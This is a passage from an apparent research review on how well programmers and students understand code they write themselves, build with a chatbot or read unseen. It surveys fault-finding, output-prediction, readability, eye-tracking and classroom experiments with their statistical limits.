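Some of these mistakes may not reflect poor understanding. Many students were answering in a second language, and any answer earned the few points on offer, so they had little reason to take care. Still, among students who had passed the first exercise's tests, those who answered its questions correctly went on to earn a median of 98 percent of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 50 percent for those who answered wrongly. After the second exercise the gap was smaller and could be due to chance.

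In an earlier study that Lehtinen and colleagues cite, about a third of introductory students also failed to explain short programs written by someone else. The students and questions differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that beginners may not know their own code much better than a stranger's. *Explain Your Code* (2026), a paper on examining students about their submissions, argues that AI has made working code weak evidence of understanding, but the Finnish results suggest that it was not very strong evidence even before AI.

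### One method written, one prompted and one never seen

To find out whether people understand code built with a chatbot more like their own code or a stranger's, researchers have to test the same people on all three. Oertel and colleagues did this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. All of them knew at least basic Java, so nobody was new to programming.

Each of the three tasks called for one Java method, similar to the Python functions in earlier sections. One method removed the last line break from a piece of text, another turned an exam percentage into a grade, and the third calculated an invoice from the type of customer and the size of the order. Each participant wrote one method alone, built another with a chatbot running Qwen3-32B, and only read the task description for the remaining one. The researchers varied which task went with which condition.

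Both of a participant's programs had to pass a set of tests before the experiment continued. Participants believed that the study was about code quality and speed, and didn't know that they would see their code again. The researchers then planted four faults in each of the two programs, and five in a ready-made solution to the task that the participant had only read about. In a grade calculator, such a mutation might look like this:

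```java
if (percentage >= 90) return "A";   // original
if (percentage > 90) return "A";    // with the planted fault
```

The faulty version gives the right grade to a student with 89 or 91 percent and the wrong one to a student with exactly 90. Participants had the task description next to the code, so they could find the fault by checking each condition against it. Someone who had written the line could also find it by remembering that they had typed `>=`.

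| | Own code | Built with the chatbot | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, simple average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per fault found, modelled | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Correct lines wrongly marked as faults, share of all marks | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
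| Found faults that participants said they spotted from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not applicable |

The modelled times adjust for differences between people and tasks, and reduce the influence of a few very slow searches. By this measure, participants took 1.3 times as long to find a fault in chatbot code as in their own, and 2.7 times as long in unseen code. Unseen code took 2.1 times as long as chatbot code. (One sentence in the paper says participants took "268% longer" with their own code than with unseen code, which reverses the comparison and overstates the difference.)

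Participants understood code they had built with a chatbot more like their own code than like a stranger's. On a scale from their own code to unseen code, the chatbot-built code fell about a sixth of the way along by modelled time and about two fifths of the way by faults found.

The difference in time per fault between chatbot code and unseen code is clear, but the difference between chatbot code and self-written code is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The margin of error for the second difference runs from 1 percent to about 60 percent more time on chatbot code. Skill mattered at least as much, since each extra point of self-rated programming ability on a five-point scale went with 37 percent less time per fault, while writing the code oneself went with 22 percent less time than using the chatbot.

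The choice of model may also have kept participants more involved with their code. Oertel and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the grade task's description ten times, and its first answer was wrong every time. Anyone who had the chatbot for that task probably had to read the code, report the errors or change something by hand. Current models would probably solve all three tasks at the first attempt, so participants could submit the answer without looking at it. But a better model might also write code closer to what people expect and therefore easier to follow.

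### Pasted descriptions and untouched lines

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Oertel and colleagues measured how much of the task description each participant had copied into prompts and what share of the final program's lines came from the chatbot. Participants who had copied more of the description took longer to find faults, as did those who had kept more of the generated lines. Those who did both took longer than the two effects added together would predict.

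This fits the zic-zac-zoe experiment, in which agent users who reworded the requirements understood their programs better. Rewording a task requires working out what the program should do, and editing the reply requires reading at least part of it. But participants chose how to prompt, and 35 people is a small sample for an analysis with this many variables.

People who considered themselves good at using AI for coding also took longer to find faults in the code they had built with a chatbot. Perhaps they were used to accepting the chatbot's answers, but the study did not examine why.

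Two participants said they couldn't remember their code because they had copied it. Ten admitted to checking the generated code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Screen recordings also show that participants ran their programs and tests about as often with the chatbot as without it, so they did not spend the time saved on extra checking.

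Writing the code by hand also taught people what could go wrong. Five participants thought their own errors had helped them later, because they had "already made the mistakes, and then you knew what to look out for." Shen and Tamkin gave a similar explanation for the Trio results. A programmer who once typed `>` and saw a test fail for a student with exactly 90 percent will probably check that line first.

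### Did people know how well they understood?

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood each program they had produced, before anyone mentioned a search for faults. Of the 33 with usable ratings, 24 gave their own code the top mark and 17 gave it to the chatbot code. Twelve rated their own code higher, three rated the chatbot code higher, and 18 rated them the same.

Each extra point in the participants' ratings was associated with about 20 percent less time per fault, although this result too is only just significant. Like the agent users in the zic-zac-zoe experiment, these participants had a fair idea of what they knew.

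This idea was imprecise, however. More than half of the participants saw no difference between their two programs, though the group found faults more slowly in the chatbot code. Because so many ratings were 5, the scale left little room to express a small difference. When the interviewers asked about AI-written code in general, everyone agreed they understood it less well than code they had written, and nine said it felt more like unknown code.

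### Memory or comprehension?

Participants found most of the faults in their own code by remembering what the line used to be. Arvan and colleagues point out that comprehension researchers have no agreed measure of understanding. Finding faults is a common task, but here it also tests memory. Multiplying the averages in the table above gives a rough estimate of how much memory helped.

| Share of all planted faults | Own code | Built with the chatbot | Never seen |
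|---|---|---|---|
| Found from memory | 52% | 27% | none |
| Found by thinking about the code | 36% | 53% | 67% |
| Missed | 12% | 20% | 33% |

Setting aside the faults they remembered, people found about 76 percent of the remaining faults in their own code, 72 percent in chatbot code and 67 percent in unseen code. Most of the advantage of self-written code therefore seems to come from memory. However, this calculation may understate any difference in comprehension, because the faults people remembered may have been the easy ones, leaving harder ones in their own code. It also relies on people knowing how they found each fault.

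Because of the generation effect, psychologists would expect people to remember material better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies that found an average effect of 0.40. *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry* cites another that found the effect about twice as large when the same people produced some of the material and only read the rest, perhaps because people who switch between the two give more attention to what they have to produce. Every participant in Oertel and colleagues' experiment switched, so a programmer who always uses a chatbot might remember more of its code than these participants did.

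Memory still helps a programmer. Someone who remembers choosing `>=` because the boundary mark should count as a pass knows something about the program that a stranger has to work out. But memories of exact lines fade, and participants searched for the faults in the same session that they produced the code, so the experiment can't show whether someone who produced a method would still have an advantage a month later.

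The planted faults also favoured authors because each one changed a line that the author had written correctly, so remembering the original could help the author spot the change. A real bug is usually something that the author wrote and believed to be right, and remembering it doesn't help. Research on proofreading suggests that authorship may be no advantage in finding such errors. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes contradictory findings on whether people spot more errors in a familiar text. In some of the work it cites, people noticed more misspellings in a passage they had previously typed out, but not when they had composed their own essay from the information in it. Prose and code differ, but the mutation task is closer to checking what a colleague or an agent has changed in one's program than to finding one's own mistakes.

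*More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by asking questions instead of planting faults. The 69 participants were 47 computer science students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. Each did one programming task of up to 75 minutes with any AI tools they liked, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and another without AI. OpenAI's o1 model then wrote up to nine questions about each person's program. For example, someone who had extended a tic-tac-toe game might be asked to find where the new code calculates how long each game lasted. The researchers removed trivial questions and marked the answers themselves.

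Participants could look at their code as they answered, but the median participant answered 87.5 percent of the questions correctly after using AI, compared with 100 percent after working alone. The loss is modest, like the one with planted faults, and as in the zic-zac-zoe experiment, part of it may come from having more code to understand. The median program earned 84 of 100 points for completeness with AI and 35 without it.

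### Who was the stranger?

For the unseen code in their experiment, Oertel and colleagues took a human-written solution to the line-break task from Apache Commons Lang, a widely used Java library, and had an AI model write the solutions to the grade and invoice tasks. One participant said that human-written code was easier to understand and gave the unseen program as an example, but an AI had written that program too.

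For these two tasks, the experiment compares AI-written code that people had worked with to AI-written code that was new to them, so it is a good test of what people gain from prompting, testing and revising a program. It provides little evidence on whether chatbot code is easier or harder to follow than a colleague's, because the researchers did not vary who had written the unseen code.

Part of the gain may come from exposure alone, because participants had spent about 14 minutes on the chatbot program and had never looked at the unseen one. A fourth condition, in which people read a finished solution for the same amount of time, would show whether working with a chatbot teaches more about a program than reading it does.

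### A small debt on a small method

Researchers use "cognitive debt" to mean several things. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, applied it to people whose minds seemed less engaged when they used AI. Their 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, and the ChatGPT users were worse at quoting from their own essays minutes later. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, object that the sample was too small for so many comparisons and that some results are reported inconsistently. They also doubt that reciting a sentence shows whether someone has understood an essay. Similarly, programmers may recognise a line of code without understanding it.

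*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) uses "cognitive debt" for a cycle in which students who keep delegating become less able to work alone, and so delegate more. This is a claim about general skill, which a single-session experiment can't test. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses the term for a team's loss of shared understanding of its software. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, use it for a gap in understanding that either a person or a team can have.

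Oertel and colleagues measured this gap for individuals working on a single task. Participants took 14 and a half minutes on average to produce a method with the chatbot and nearly 25 minutes without it. Searching for faults afterwards took only 30 seconds longer in the chatbot code, but participants missed one in five faults there, compared with about one in nine in their own code. A missed fault that reaches users can easily take up more than the ten or so minutes the chatbot saved.

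The experiment also supports two claims that had rested mainly on experience. Storey argues that people build at least a partial mental model of code when they write it, even if it is messy, but may not when they accept generated code. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other sources by practitioners, and concluded that cognitive debt can build up unnoticed even when the code works and passes its tests. Every program in the experiment had passed the same tests, yet people knew the programs they had written better than the others.

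Nobody has measured how this debt grows in a larger program. Three participants saw little or no difference for tasks this small but expected one to appear as programs grew. Reports from longer projects are consistent with this expectation. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students who spent eight weeks building an app at Karlstad University in Sweden, most often with ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Some accepted code that they didn't understand and got stuck when they had to change it later in the project. Another student avoided this problem with generated code: "I rewrote it and made sure I understood it before I used it."

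Diaries can show that this happens, but not how often, or whether the same students would have got stuck on their own code. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) surveyed 33 students from a course in which they built whole applications with coding agents. The students credited themselves with half of the ideas but only a fifth of the code, and most said they couldn't explain the code to a colleague. None of them had written an application of that size by hand for comparison, so the survey can't show whether they could have explained code they wrote themselves.

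## How does reading AI-written code differ from reading human-written code?

Oertel and colleagues found that people searched a program faster if they had helped to produce it, but the experiment couldn't show whether AI-written code is harder to read than a colleague's. Someone who reads AI-written code often hasn't written any of it, but the same is true of a colleague's code. Reading the two could still differ because AI-written code may have different properties, such as its length, style or typical mistakes, and because the reader may trust it more or less than a person's work.

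### Beginners predict what code will do

The most detailed evidence on beginners comes from the output prediction experiment that Zi and colleagues ran in late 2024 with 32 CS1 students at Northeastern University. The students had learned Python and had completed no other computing course.

Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. Each task began with an English description of a function and one example input and output. The student predicted what the function should return for three inputs, then read Code Llama's code for the same problem and predicted what that code would return for the same inputs. Half of the tasks used faulty code, and the researchers told students that the code might have bugs.

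One problem, `reverseWords`, is the reverse-and-sort function described earlier. Without its comments, the faulty version looks like this:

```python
def reverseWords(words):
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    words.sort()
    words = [word[::-1] for word in words]
    return words
```

In Python, `word[::-1]` gives the word spelled backwards. The outer square brackets enclose a list comprehension, which builds a new list by reversing every word. The correct version only reverses each word and then sorts the list.

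| Step, starting from `["dog", "cat"]` | Correct version | Faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse each word | `["god", "tac"]` | `["god", "tac"]` |
| Sort the list | `["god", "tac"]` | `["god", "tac"]` |
| Reverse each word again | no such step | `["dog", "cat"]` |
| Result | `["god", "tac"]` | `["dog", "cat"]` |

Sorting changes nothing because "god" already comes before "tac". The extra line then undoes the reversal, so the faulty function returns the same words it received. A student who assumes the code matches the description will wrongly predict "god", "tac".

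Students got all three predictions right in 59.3 percent of tasks when they worked from the description, but in only 32.5 percent when they worked from the code. About 81 percent of their individual predictions from descriptions were right, compared with about 46 percent of those from code. Misunderstanding the problem explains only some of the failures with code, because students predicted correctly from the code in just 42 percent of the 95 tasks where they had predicted everything correctly from the description.

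Students did much better on correct code than on faulty code, but the design makes this result hard to interpret. Students had just worked out from the description what the code should return, and repeating those answers earned full marks only when the code was correct. The difference may therefore reflect how often students reused their answers more than how well they followed each kind of code.

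Neither comments nor complexity made a clear difference. Zi and colleagues defined complexity as the use of loops, list comprehensions or functions that call themselves. With 160 tasks, they could have missed a modest effect. They also seem to have applied the definition loosely, since they classed a version of `reverseWords` as not complex even though it contains a loop.

### Unfamiliar Python and misplaced trust

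Of the 32 students, 18 said the code contained Python features they didn't know. One had never seen two colons used as they are in `word[::-1]`. Thirteen didn't know a library function such as `join`, which combines pieces of text, and seven were missing a basic concept. One student thought recursion, a standard technique in which a function calls itself, was a mistake.

Fourteen students commented on the code's style. One, who had learned to write the `for` line of a loop first, said of a list comprehension, "I never did it the way the AI generated." Half of the students came across code they thought was wrong, but they couldn't predict its output.

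English was also a barrier, mainly in the descriptions. The seven students raised speaking only other languages got 68 percent of their predictions from descriptions right, compared with 82 percent for those raised with English and another language and 88 percent for those raised with English alone. When predicting from code, the three groups scored 42, 49 and 43 percent, with no clear difference. Seven students is a very small sample, but a learner who has trouble with the description may also have trouble with a chatbot's explanation.

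Zi and colleagues also looked for automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is correct. Of the 32 students, 29 at least once gave the same answer for the code as for the description, even though the code returned something else. Only three said they assumed the code would work as described.

Some of these answers may have been guesses. The web page required an answer for every input, so students who couldn't follow the code still had to type something, and the answer from the description was the obvious choice. A warning might correct misplaced trust, but it wouldn't help students who don't know what `[::-1]` means.

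In an earlier study, *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) asked 120 students who had completed CS1 to write prompts for simple functions, working from examples of inputs and outputs. The researchers tested the AI's code for the students because beginners may not understand generated code, and may have so little confidence in their own judgement that they trust the system instead.

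Even with this help, the students eventually got working code only 57 percent of the time, according to Zi and colleagues, who used the study's problems and descriptions. The study's title refers to a misunderstanding on both sides, since the model often failed to produce working code from the students' descriptions and the students struggled to work out how to change the descriptions that failed. A student who can't tell what the code does will find it hard to say what it should do differently.

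The students in Zi and colleagues' study read no human-written code, so the results don't show that AI-written code is harder for beginners to understand. Beginners struggled with other people's programs before chatbots existed. The code in the study came from Code Llama, a 2023 model, and the researchers deliberately chose faulty code for half of the tasks. Current models make far fewer mistakes on problems of this size, so a student who trusts their code will be right much more often.

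### Tidy code with different faults

AI-written code is about as readable as human-written code by most recent measurements. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 2,735 Python tasks. The human-written code consisted of 1,000 functions from open-source projects and 1,735 popular solutions from LeetCode, a programming puzzle site, all from before 2022, when few programmers used AI. Five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3, wrote code for the same tasks.

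A statistical model scored each piece of code for readability, based on features such as line length, naming and layout. The AI version scored higher in 57 percent of the comparisons with open-source functions and 51 percent of those with puzzle solutions, so the difference was small. The model is also imperfect, since its ratings matched human labels of readable or not readable for 77.5 percent of 360 snippets.

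Two of the researchers then examined 1,000 pairs by hand and recorded what was wrong with the less readable version in each. They used the most readable AI version for each task, so the comparison favors AI. The table shows how the faults were distributed within each kind of code.

| Fault | Share of faults in human-written code | Share of faults in AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Missing comments | 27% | 7% |
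| Inconsistent style | 26% | 10% |
| Needless complexity | 19% | 33% |
| Poor structure | 11% | 11% |
| Poor names | 10% | 15% |
| Comments that repeat the code | 1% | 17% |
| Other | 6% | 7% |

AI models tended to put too much into their code, whereas people tended to leave things out. The AI code also had faults that the researchers had not listed in advance, such as several variables that did the same job and unexplained calls to unfamiliar libraries.

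Dantas and Maia (2026), in *Code readability assessment and improvement*, reported a result more favourable to AI, whose code often had fewer readability problems than human-written answers on Stack Overflow. They collected Java code for 327 programming questions from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Stack Overflow, and checked it with SonarLint, a tool that flags breaches of coding conventions. But Stack Overflow answers are quick illustrations, and people may write them less carefully than code for a real project.

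Studies seem to conflict on whether AI-written code is shorter and simpler than human-written code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. The AI versions had about half as many lines and branches (points where a program can take different paths) as the human versions. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found only tiny differences in structure between AI-written and human-written code in real projects.

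The two studies examined different kinds of AI code. Improta and colleagues analysed unedited code that models, most of them now old, wrote from a short description of each function. The human versions came from working projects, where functions may gain special cases over the years. Mao and colleagues analysed AI code that developers had chosen to keep and had often edited. They also matched each piece with human-written code of similar length, so their results are weak evidence on whether AI code is shorter. A student who pastes in a chatbot's reply unchanged gets code closer to what Improta and colleagues studied.

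Short code isn't always better or easier to understand. Leaving out the check for an empty list makes the averaging function from earlier shorter, but the reader then has to notice that the check is missing.

Mao and colleagues found that AI-written files contained more comments. But they identified AI code by looking for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT", so their sample may overrepresent programmers who like to write comments.

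Asking an AI system to improve readability doesn't reliably make code simpler. *Do AI Agents Really Improve Code Readability?* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had made to improve readability. The code often grew longer and scored lower on a standard index of maintainability. That index penalises length, so even a useful explanatory step would lower the score.

### Professional habits in a beginner's program

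Most of these measurements reflect what experienced programmers find readable, and a beginner may need something else. An experienced programmer might prefer this version of `reverseWords`:

```python
def reverseWords(words):
    return sorted(word[::-1] for word in words)
```

The line has no spare variables or repeated steps, and an experienced Python programmer can understand it at a glance. A beginner has to know that `[::-1]` reverses a word, that the `for` at the end applies this to every word, and that `sorted` returns a new list in order. Someone who doesn't know one of these can't easily work it out from the rest of the line. A loop that reverses one word at a time takes more lines, but a CS1 student has practised each step and can print the list after any of them.

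Zi and colleagues judged the code that their students had found unfamiliar to be concise, typical Python. Introductory courses tend to teach general structures such as loops first and often leave Python's shortcuts for later. In their comments, 23 students described code as easy to read and 16 described code as hard to read, so some must have said both.

A beginner would probably have as much trouble with a professional's program, since models learned these shortcuts from code that people wrote. But beginners meet such code more often when they use a chatbot. Teachers choose examples that match what a class has covered, while a chatbot may use any part of the language unless the student tells it not to.

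Beginners and experts may also disagree about comments. Ye and colleagues counted a comment as a fault if it only repeated the code. An expert gains nothing from a note that says "reverse each word" above `word[::-1]`, but for a student who has never seen two colons in brackets, it may be the only clue to what the code does. Too many comments can also get in the way. In Zi and colleagues' study, five students complained of too many comments and four of too few.

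Learners have some influence over the style of the code they get. When Ye and colleagues added instructions about style, or about what to avoid, to their prompts, Claude 4.6 wrote code with higher readability scores. But the wording of prompts explained less than 30 percent of the variation in those scores. The study included no beginners, so it doesn't show whether asking for "code that a first-year student can follow" would help them.

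### Do people read code differently if they think AI wrote it?

Researchers can show people the same code with different labels to separate the effect of trust from that of the code itself. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, did this with 32 professionals from 20 organisations, who averaged seven years of experience. Each participant reviewed four short Python files while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. People had written all the code, but labels attributed some passages to a fictional chatbot called CodeForgeAI. Some participants saw a passage with the label, and others saw the same passage without it.

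Participants looked longer at code they believed an AI had written. Labeling the code as AI-written added about 5 seconds to the 15 they normally spent on one six-line passage. It added about 15 seconds, or 60 percent, on a more complex 25-line passage, but made little difference on very short ones.

Participants did not read code more closely when it had the label, at least by the researchers' measure, which was the length of their eye movements. People's eyes tend to move in short jumps when they read code carefully, and the jumps were about the same length with and without the label. Several participants believed they had read the labelled code more thoroughly.

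One developer found odd code more suspicious when it came from an AI. If a person had written it, the developer would assume that "they went through the effort of writing this, so there's probably a reason," but the same code from an AI just seemed strange.

Distrust may not account for all the extra time. The label was highlighted on screen and included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the participants said they used the prompt in their review. Checking code against a prompt takes time whether or not the reader trusts the code. Khojah and colleagues also planted faults in the files but did not measure how many of them the participants found, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

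Professionals say they trust AI-written code less than human-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of people who review proposed changes to software, 64.9 percent reported initially trusting AI-written changes less than human-written ones, and 10.9 percent reported trusting them more. Years of experience did not predict the difference. All the respondents review code, so the result may not extend to students in a first programming course.

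Two older experiments included people with little programming experience, but they are mainly of historical interest because they used early versions of GitHub Copilot, which were much weaker than today's tools. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 people, mostly students, to repair Java programs that Copilot had written. The participants had programmed for 5.5 years on average, but 12 had only just finished an introductory Java course.

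The researchers told half of the participants where the code came from. These participants fixed 57.7 percent of the bugs, compared with 44.6 percent for the others, and reported a heavier workload. The result is barely statistically significant. The informed participants also used Copilot more often during the repairs, which may have helped them as much as extra vigilance did.

Of the 14 participants who weren't told that an AI had written the code, 11 never realised it. Many of the 28 praised the code's layout and names, but they also found mistakes that they thought no person would make. For example, in a program for managing a zoo, Copilot had given lions feathers. Programmers can often make sense of another person's slips because they have made similar ones, so readers may have had less idea where to look for mistakes like Copilot's.

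Al Madi (2022), in *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, came closest to a direct comparison that included beginners. He observed 21 students, from CS1 to the fourth year, as they built a text version of Minesweeper. Each worked for 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 minutes with a human partner, typing for half of that time and watching for the other half. Five programmers who didn't know the code's origin rated the code from the Copilot and human-partner sessions about equally readable.

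The students paid less attention to the code when they worked with Copilot. Among the 15 with usable recordings, the average time spent looking at each word or symbol was 585 milliseconds with Copilot, 696 when they typed alongside a partner and 664 when they watched the partner type. This may reflect automation bias, and Al Madi saw some students accept suggestions after barely looking at them. Speed may also explain the difference, because a person types slowly enough to give an observer time to look, while Copilot inserts whole lines at once.

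These students looked less at AI code, while the professionals in Khojah and colleagues' experiment looked longer at code labeled as AI-written. Their different tasks may explain this. The professionals only had to review code, but the students were trying to build a game, and reading every suggestion would have slowed them down. A learner with an assignment to finish is in much the same position as the students.

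Al Madi did not report the CS1 students' results separately or test anyone's understanding. No experiment appears to have compared how well beginners understand similar human-written and AI-written programs. Qiao and colleagues observed in their review that studies of AI assistance had mostly examined how quickly and how well people program, and rarely what they comprehend. A good test would use programs of similar length and difficulty. It would also label each one as human-written or AI-written independently of who actually wrote it, so that researchers could tell whether beginners were reacting to the code or to the label.

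Telling beginners that an AI wrote the code may not be enough to make them read it critically. Zi and colleagues warned their students about bugs, but nearly all the students still gave at least one answer that fitted the description but not the code. The participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment did better when they knew the code's origin, but most had years of programming experience, and all could run the program to see what went wrong. Zi and colleagues' students could only read the code, so a student who suspected a bug in `reverseWords` still had to know what `[::-1]` does to find it.

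## Why do some studies find no loss of understanding?

In the Trio trial, programmers with an AI assistant scored about 15 percentage points lower than those without one. In the New South Wales experiment, ChatGPT users scored 12 points lower than Google users. Four other research groups found no clear loss on average. Their participants ranged from ten-year-old beginners to graduate students, and no single explanation fits all four results.

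### Practice between AI answers

The oldest of the four experiments used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and is now mainly of historical interest. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners*, Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues (2023) taught Python to 69 learners aged 10 to 17. None had written text-based code before, though most had used tools such as Scratch, in which children build programs from ready-made blocks.

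The course ran online for three weeks. The researchers paired learners with similar scores on a Scratch test and randomly gave one learner in each pair access to Codex. The learners then worked through up to 45 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, they wrote a program, which Codex could do for those who had it. In the second, everyone changed a program by hand. For example, a learner might have Codex write a program that adds up a list of numbers, and then have to make it add only the even ones.

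Learners who had Codex averaged 80 percent on the writing tasks, compared with 44 percent for those who didn't. The two groups did about equally well when neither had AI.

| Task without AI | Had used Codex (33 learners) | Never had Codex (36 learners) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing programs, during the course | 66% | 58% |
| Writing programs, one day after the course | 61% | 63% |
| Changing programs, one day after | 60% | 59% |
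| Writing programs, a week later | 59% | 50% |
| Changing programs, a week later | 48% | 35% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The second task in each pair probably helped the Codex group. Learners handed in Codex's program unchanged in half of the tasks where they used it, but the second task then required them to read a program closely enough to alter it. Kazemitabaar and colleagues acknowledge that learners may have learned Python from this practice. No group used Codex without the second tasks, so the experiment can't show how much those tasks helped.

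The comparison group also saw finished code. Anyone who gave up on a writing task got the correct solution and had to modify it instead of writing their own. Both groups could ask instructors for help and got personal feedback on every wrong answer, which few people get when they learn with a chatbot at home.

The practice may not have protected every learner's understanding. *How Novices Use LLM-Based Code Generators to Solve CS1 Coding Tasks* (Kazemitabaar, Hou and colleagues, 2023) followed up on the 33 learners who had Codex. Getting the whole program from a single prompt was associated with the highest scores on the writing tasks and the lowest on the modification tasks that followed. Learners chose how to use Codex, so weaker learners may have been more likely to use it this way.

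### When gains and losses cancel

A chatbot can affect individual students a great deal without changing the class average. Suppose 40 equally able students would average 60 percent on a test without a chatbot. With one, 20 of them ask for explanations and gain 10 points each, while the other 20 ask for solutions and lose 10 points each. The class still averages 60. If 30 of the 40 ask for solutions instead, the average falls to 55, even though the chatbot's effect on each kind of student is the same as before.

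Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, give an explanation of this kind for two laboratory experiments at a German university. Nearly four in five of their students had never used Python, and most of the rest were beginners. Students took a 20-question test, had 45 minutes for a Python course of 24 short lessons, each with an exercise, and then took a similar test. A randomly chosen half could ask ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) for help during the course but not the tests.

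In the first experiment, with 107 students, the ChatGPT group solved 5.4 more questions on the second test than on the first, and the others solved 4.8 more. In the second experiment, with 69 students, the improvements were 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference between the groups is statistically significant.

The laboratory's computers accidentally blocked copying and pasting in the first experiment. The researchers allowed it in the second, and the share of messages asking for a solution rose from 42 to 64 percent. Students with ChatGPT completed about 1.7 more exercises than those in the first experiment, after adjusting for their backgrounds. But they scored 1.4 questions lower on the final test than students in the first experiment who had completed the same number of exercises.

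Lehmann and colleagues conclude that asking for solutions lets students cover more topics but leaves them with a weaker understanding of each. In their analysis, each extra exercise was worth about 0.67 questions on the final test, so the two effects nearly cancel:

1.7 × 0.67 − 1.4 ≈ −0.3 questions

This cancellation may arise partly because the researchers counted exercises that ChatGPT had solved as completed. If copying an answer taught students nothing, their exercise count would still rise while their test score stayed the same. The calculation would then show them covering more topics but understanding each one less. The result for explanation requests has a similar problem, because these requests were associated with better scores only among students who had completed the same number of exercises. Overall, they had no relation to final scores.

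Large opposite effects should also make scores more spread out. If scores in the invented class had a standard deviation of 15 points without a chatbot, it would rise to about 18 with one. In the German experiments, students' improvements varied about as much with ChatGPT as without it. Large opposite effects therefore seem unlikely, though there could still be modest ones.

A simpler explanation is that students did much of the work themselves. Those with ChatGPT sent it about four messages on average while completing 16 exercises in the first experiment, and about eight while completing 18 in the second. They probably did more than half of the exercises without asking ChatGPT anything. All students also had to stay for the full 45 minutes, so those who saved time could spend it on the next lesson. They earned a euro for each question they solved on the final test. In the New South Wales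 experiment, by contrast, ChatGPT users finished sooner.

Lehmann and colleagues did find a loss in two graduate programming courses at a Dutch university in 2023. They couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they compared the homework of 113 students with answers they had generated using GPT-3.5. For each earlier answer identical to one of ChatGPT's, a student's grade on every later question was about two points lower out of 100. A second estimate, which used ChatGPT's outages to isolate the causal effect, was a loss of six points. Taken literally, that means ten copied answers would lower a student's grade on later questions by 60 points, but homework grades in these courses averaged 95, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

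### Familiar applications

The other two experiments recruited more experienced students and had them extend existing web applications. In an experiment separate from their literature review, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to a sports app of about 3,800 lines. All the students added one feature without AI and then the other with GitHub Copilot, and they had 30 minutes for each.

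With Copilot, students passed 7.2 of 13 automatic tests on average, compared with 4.2 without it. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the app, such as how it would behave if someone removed a block of code. They scored 48 percent after using Copilot and 52 percent after working without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59).

The fixed order may have hidden a loss. By the time students used Copilot, they had already worked on the app for up to half an hour and answered one set of questions about it, which may have raised their second score, though tiredness could have lowered it. The questions were also more about the existing app than the code students had just added. The agent users who built zic-zac-zoe had trouble with questions about their own code, and this test could have missed a similar gap.

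Qiao and colleagues also compared the eight students who understood the app best after using Copilot with the other seven. After writing or pasting code, the eight went back to look at the code about 11 times each, while the others did so about twice. The eight spent 8 percent of their time reading Copilot's replies, and the others spent 24 percent. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first solution but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions. Checking code may improve understanding, but stronger programmers may also check more.

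Prior knowledge may matter even more in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which asked 21 students with an average of four to five years of programming experience to add user registration to an online shop. Eleven could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and ten could only search the web. Everyone then had to add a login feature with no outside help. Many had recently built similar features in a course, so they could draw on that knowledge whether or not they had ChatGPT.

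Six of the 11 students with ChatGPT finished the registration feature, compared with four of the 10 without it. The researchers tested comprehension by asking students to sketch how the parts of the system fitted together and to judge statements about the code. The ChatGPT group averaged 59 percent and the other group 62 percent. Only three of the 21 students finished the login feature, so that task was too hard to show a difference between the groups.

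The researchers then sorted the students by how much they relied on AI. They called eight "AI-steered", meaning they needed AI to understand the system or plan the change. Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT finished the registration feature, but none of the eight finished the login feature. The eight averaged 36 percent for comprehension, while the other 13 averaged about 75 percent.

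This gap is less informative than it looks because Alakmeh and colleagues used the comprehension results to help decide whom to classify as AI-steered. Three of the eight also had no access to ChatGPT during the experiment, so using it then can't explain their low scores. Years of relying on AI may have left them with weak skills, or they may have come to rely on it because their skills were already weak.

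### How large a loss could these studies have missed?

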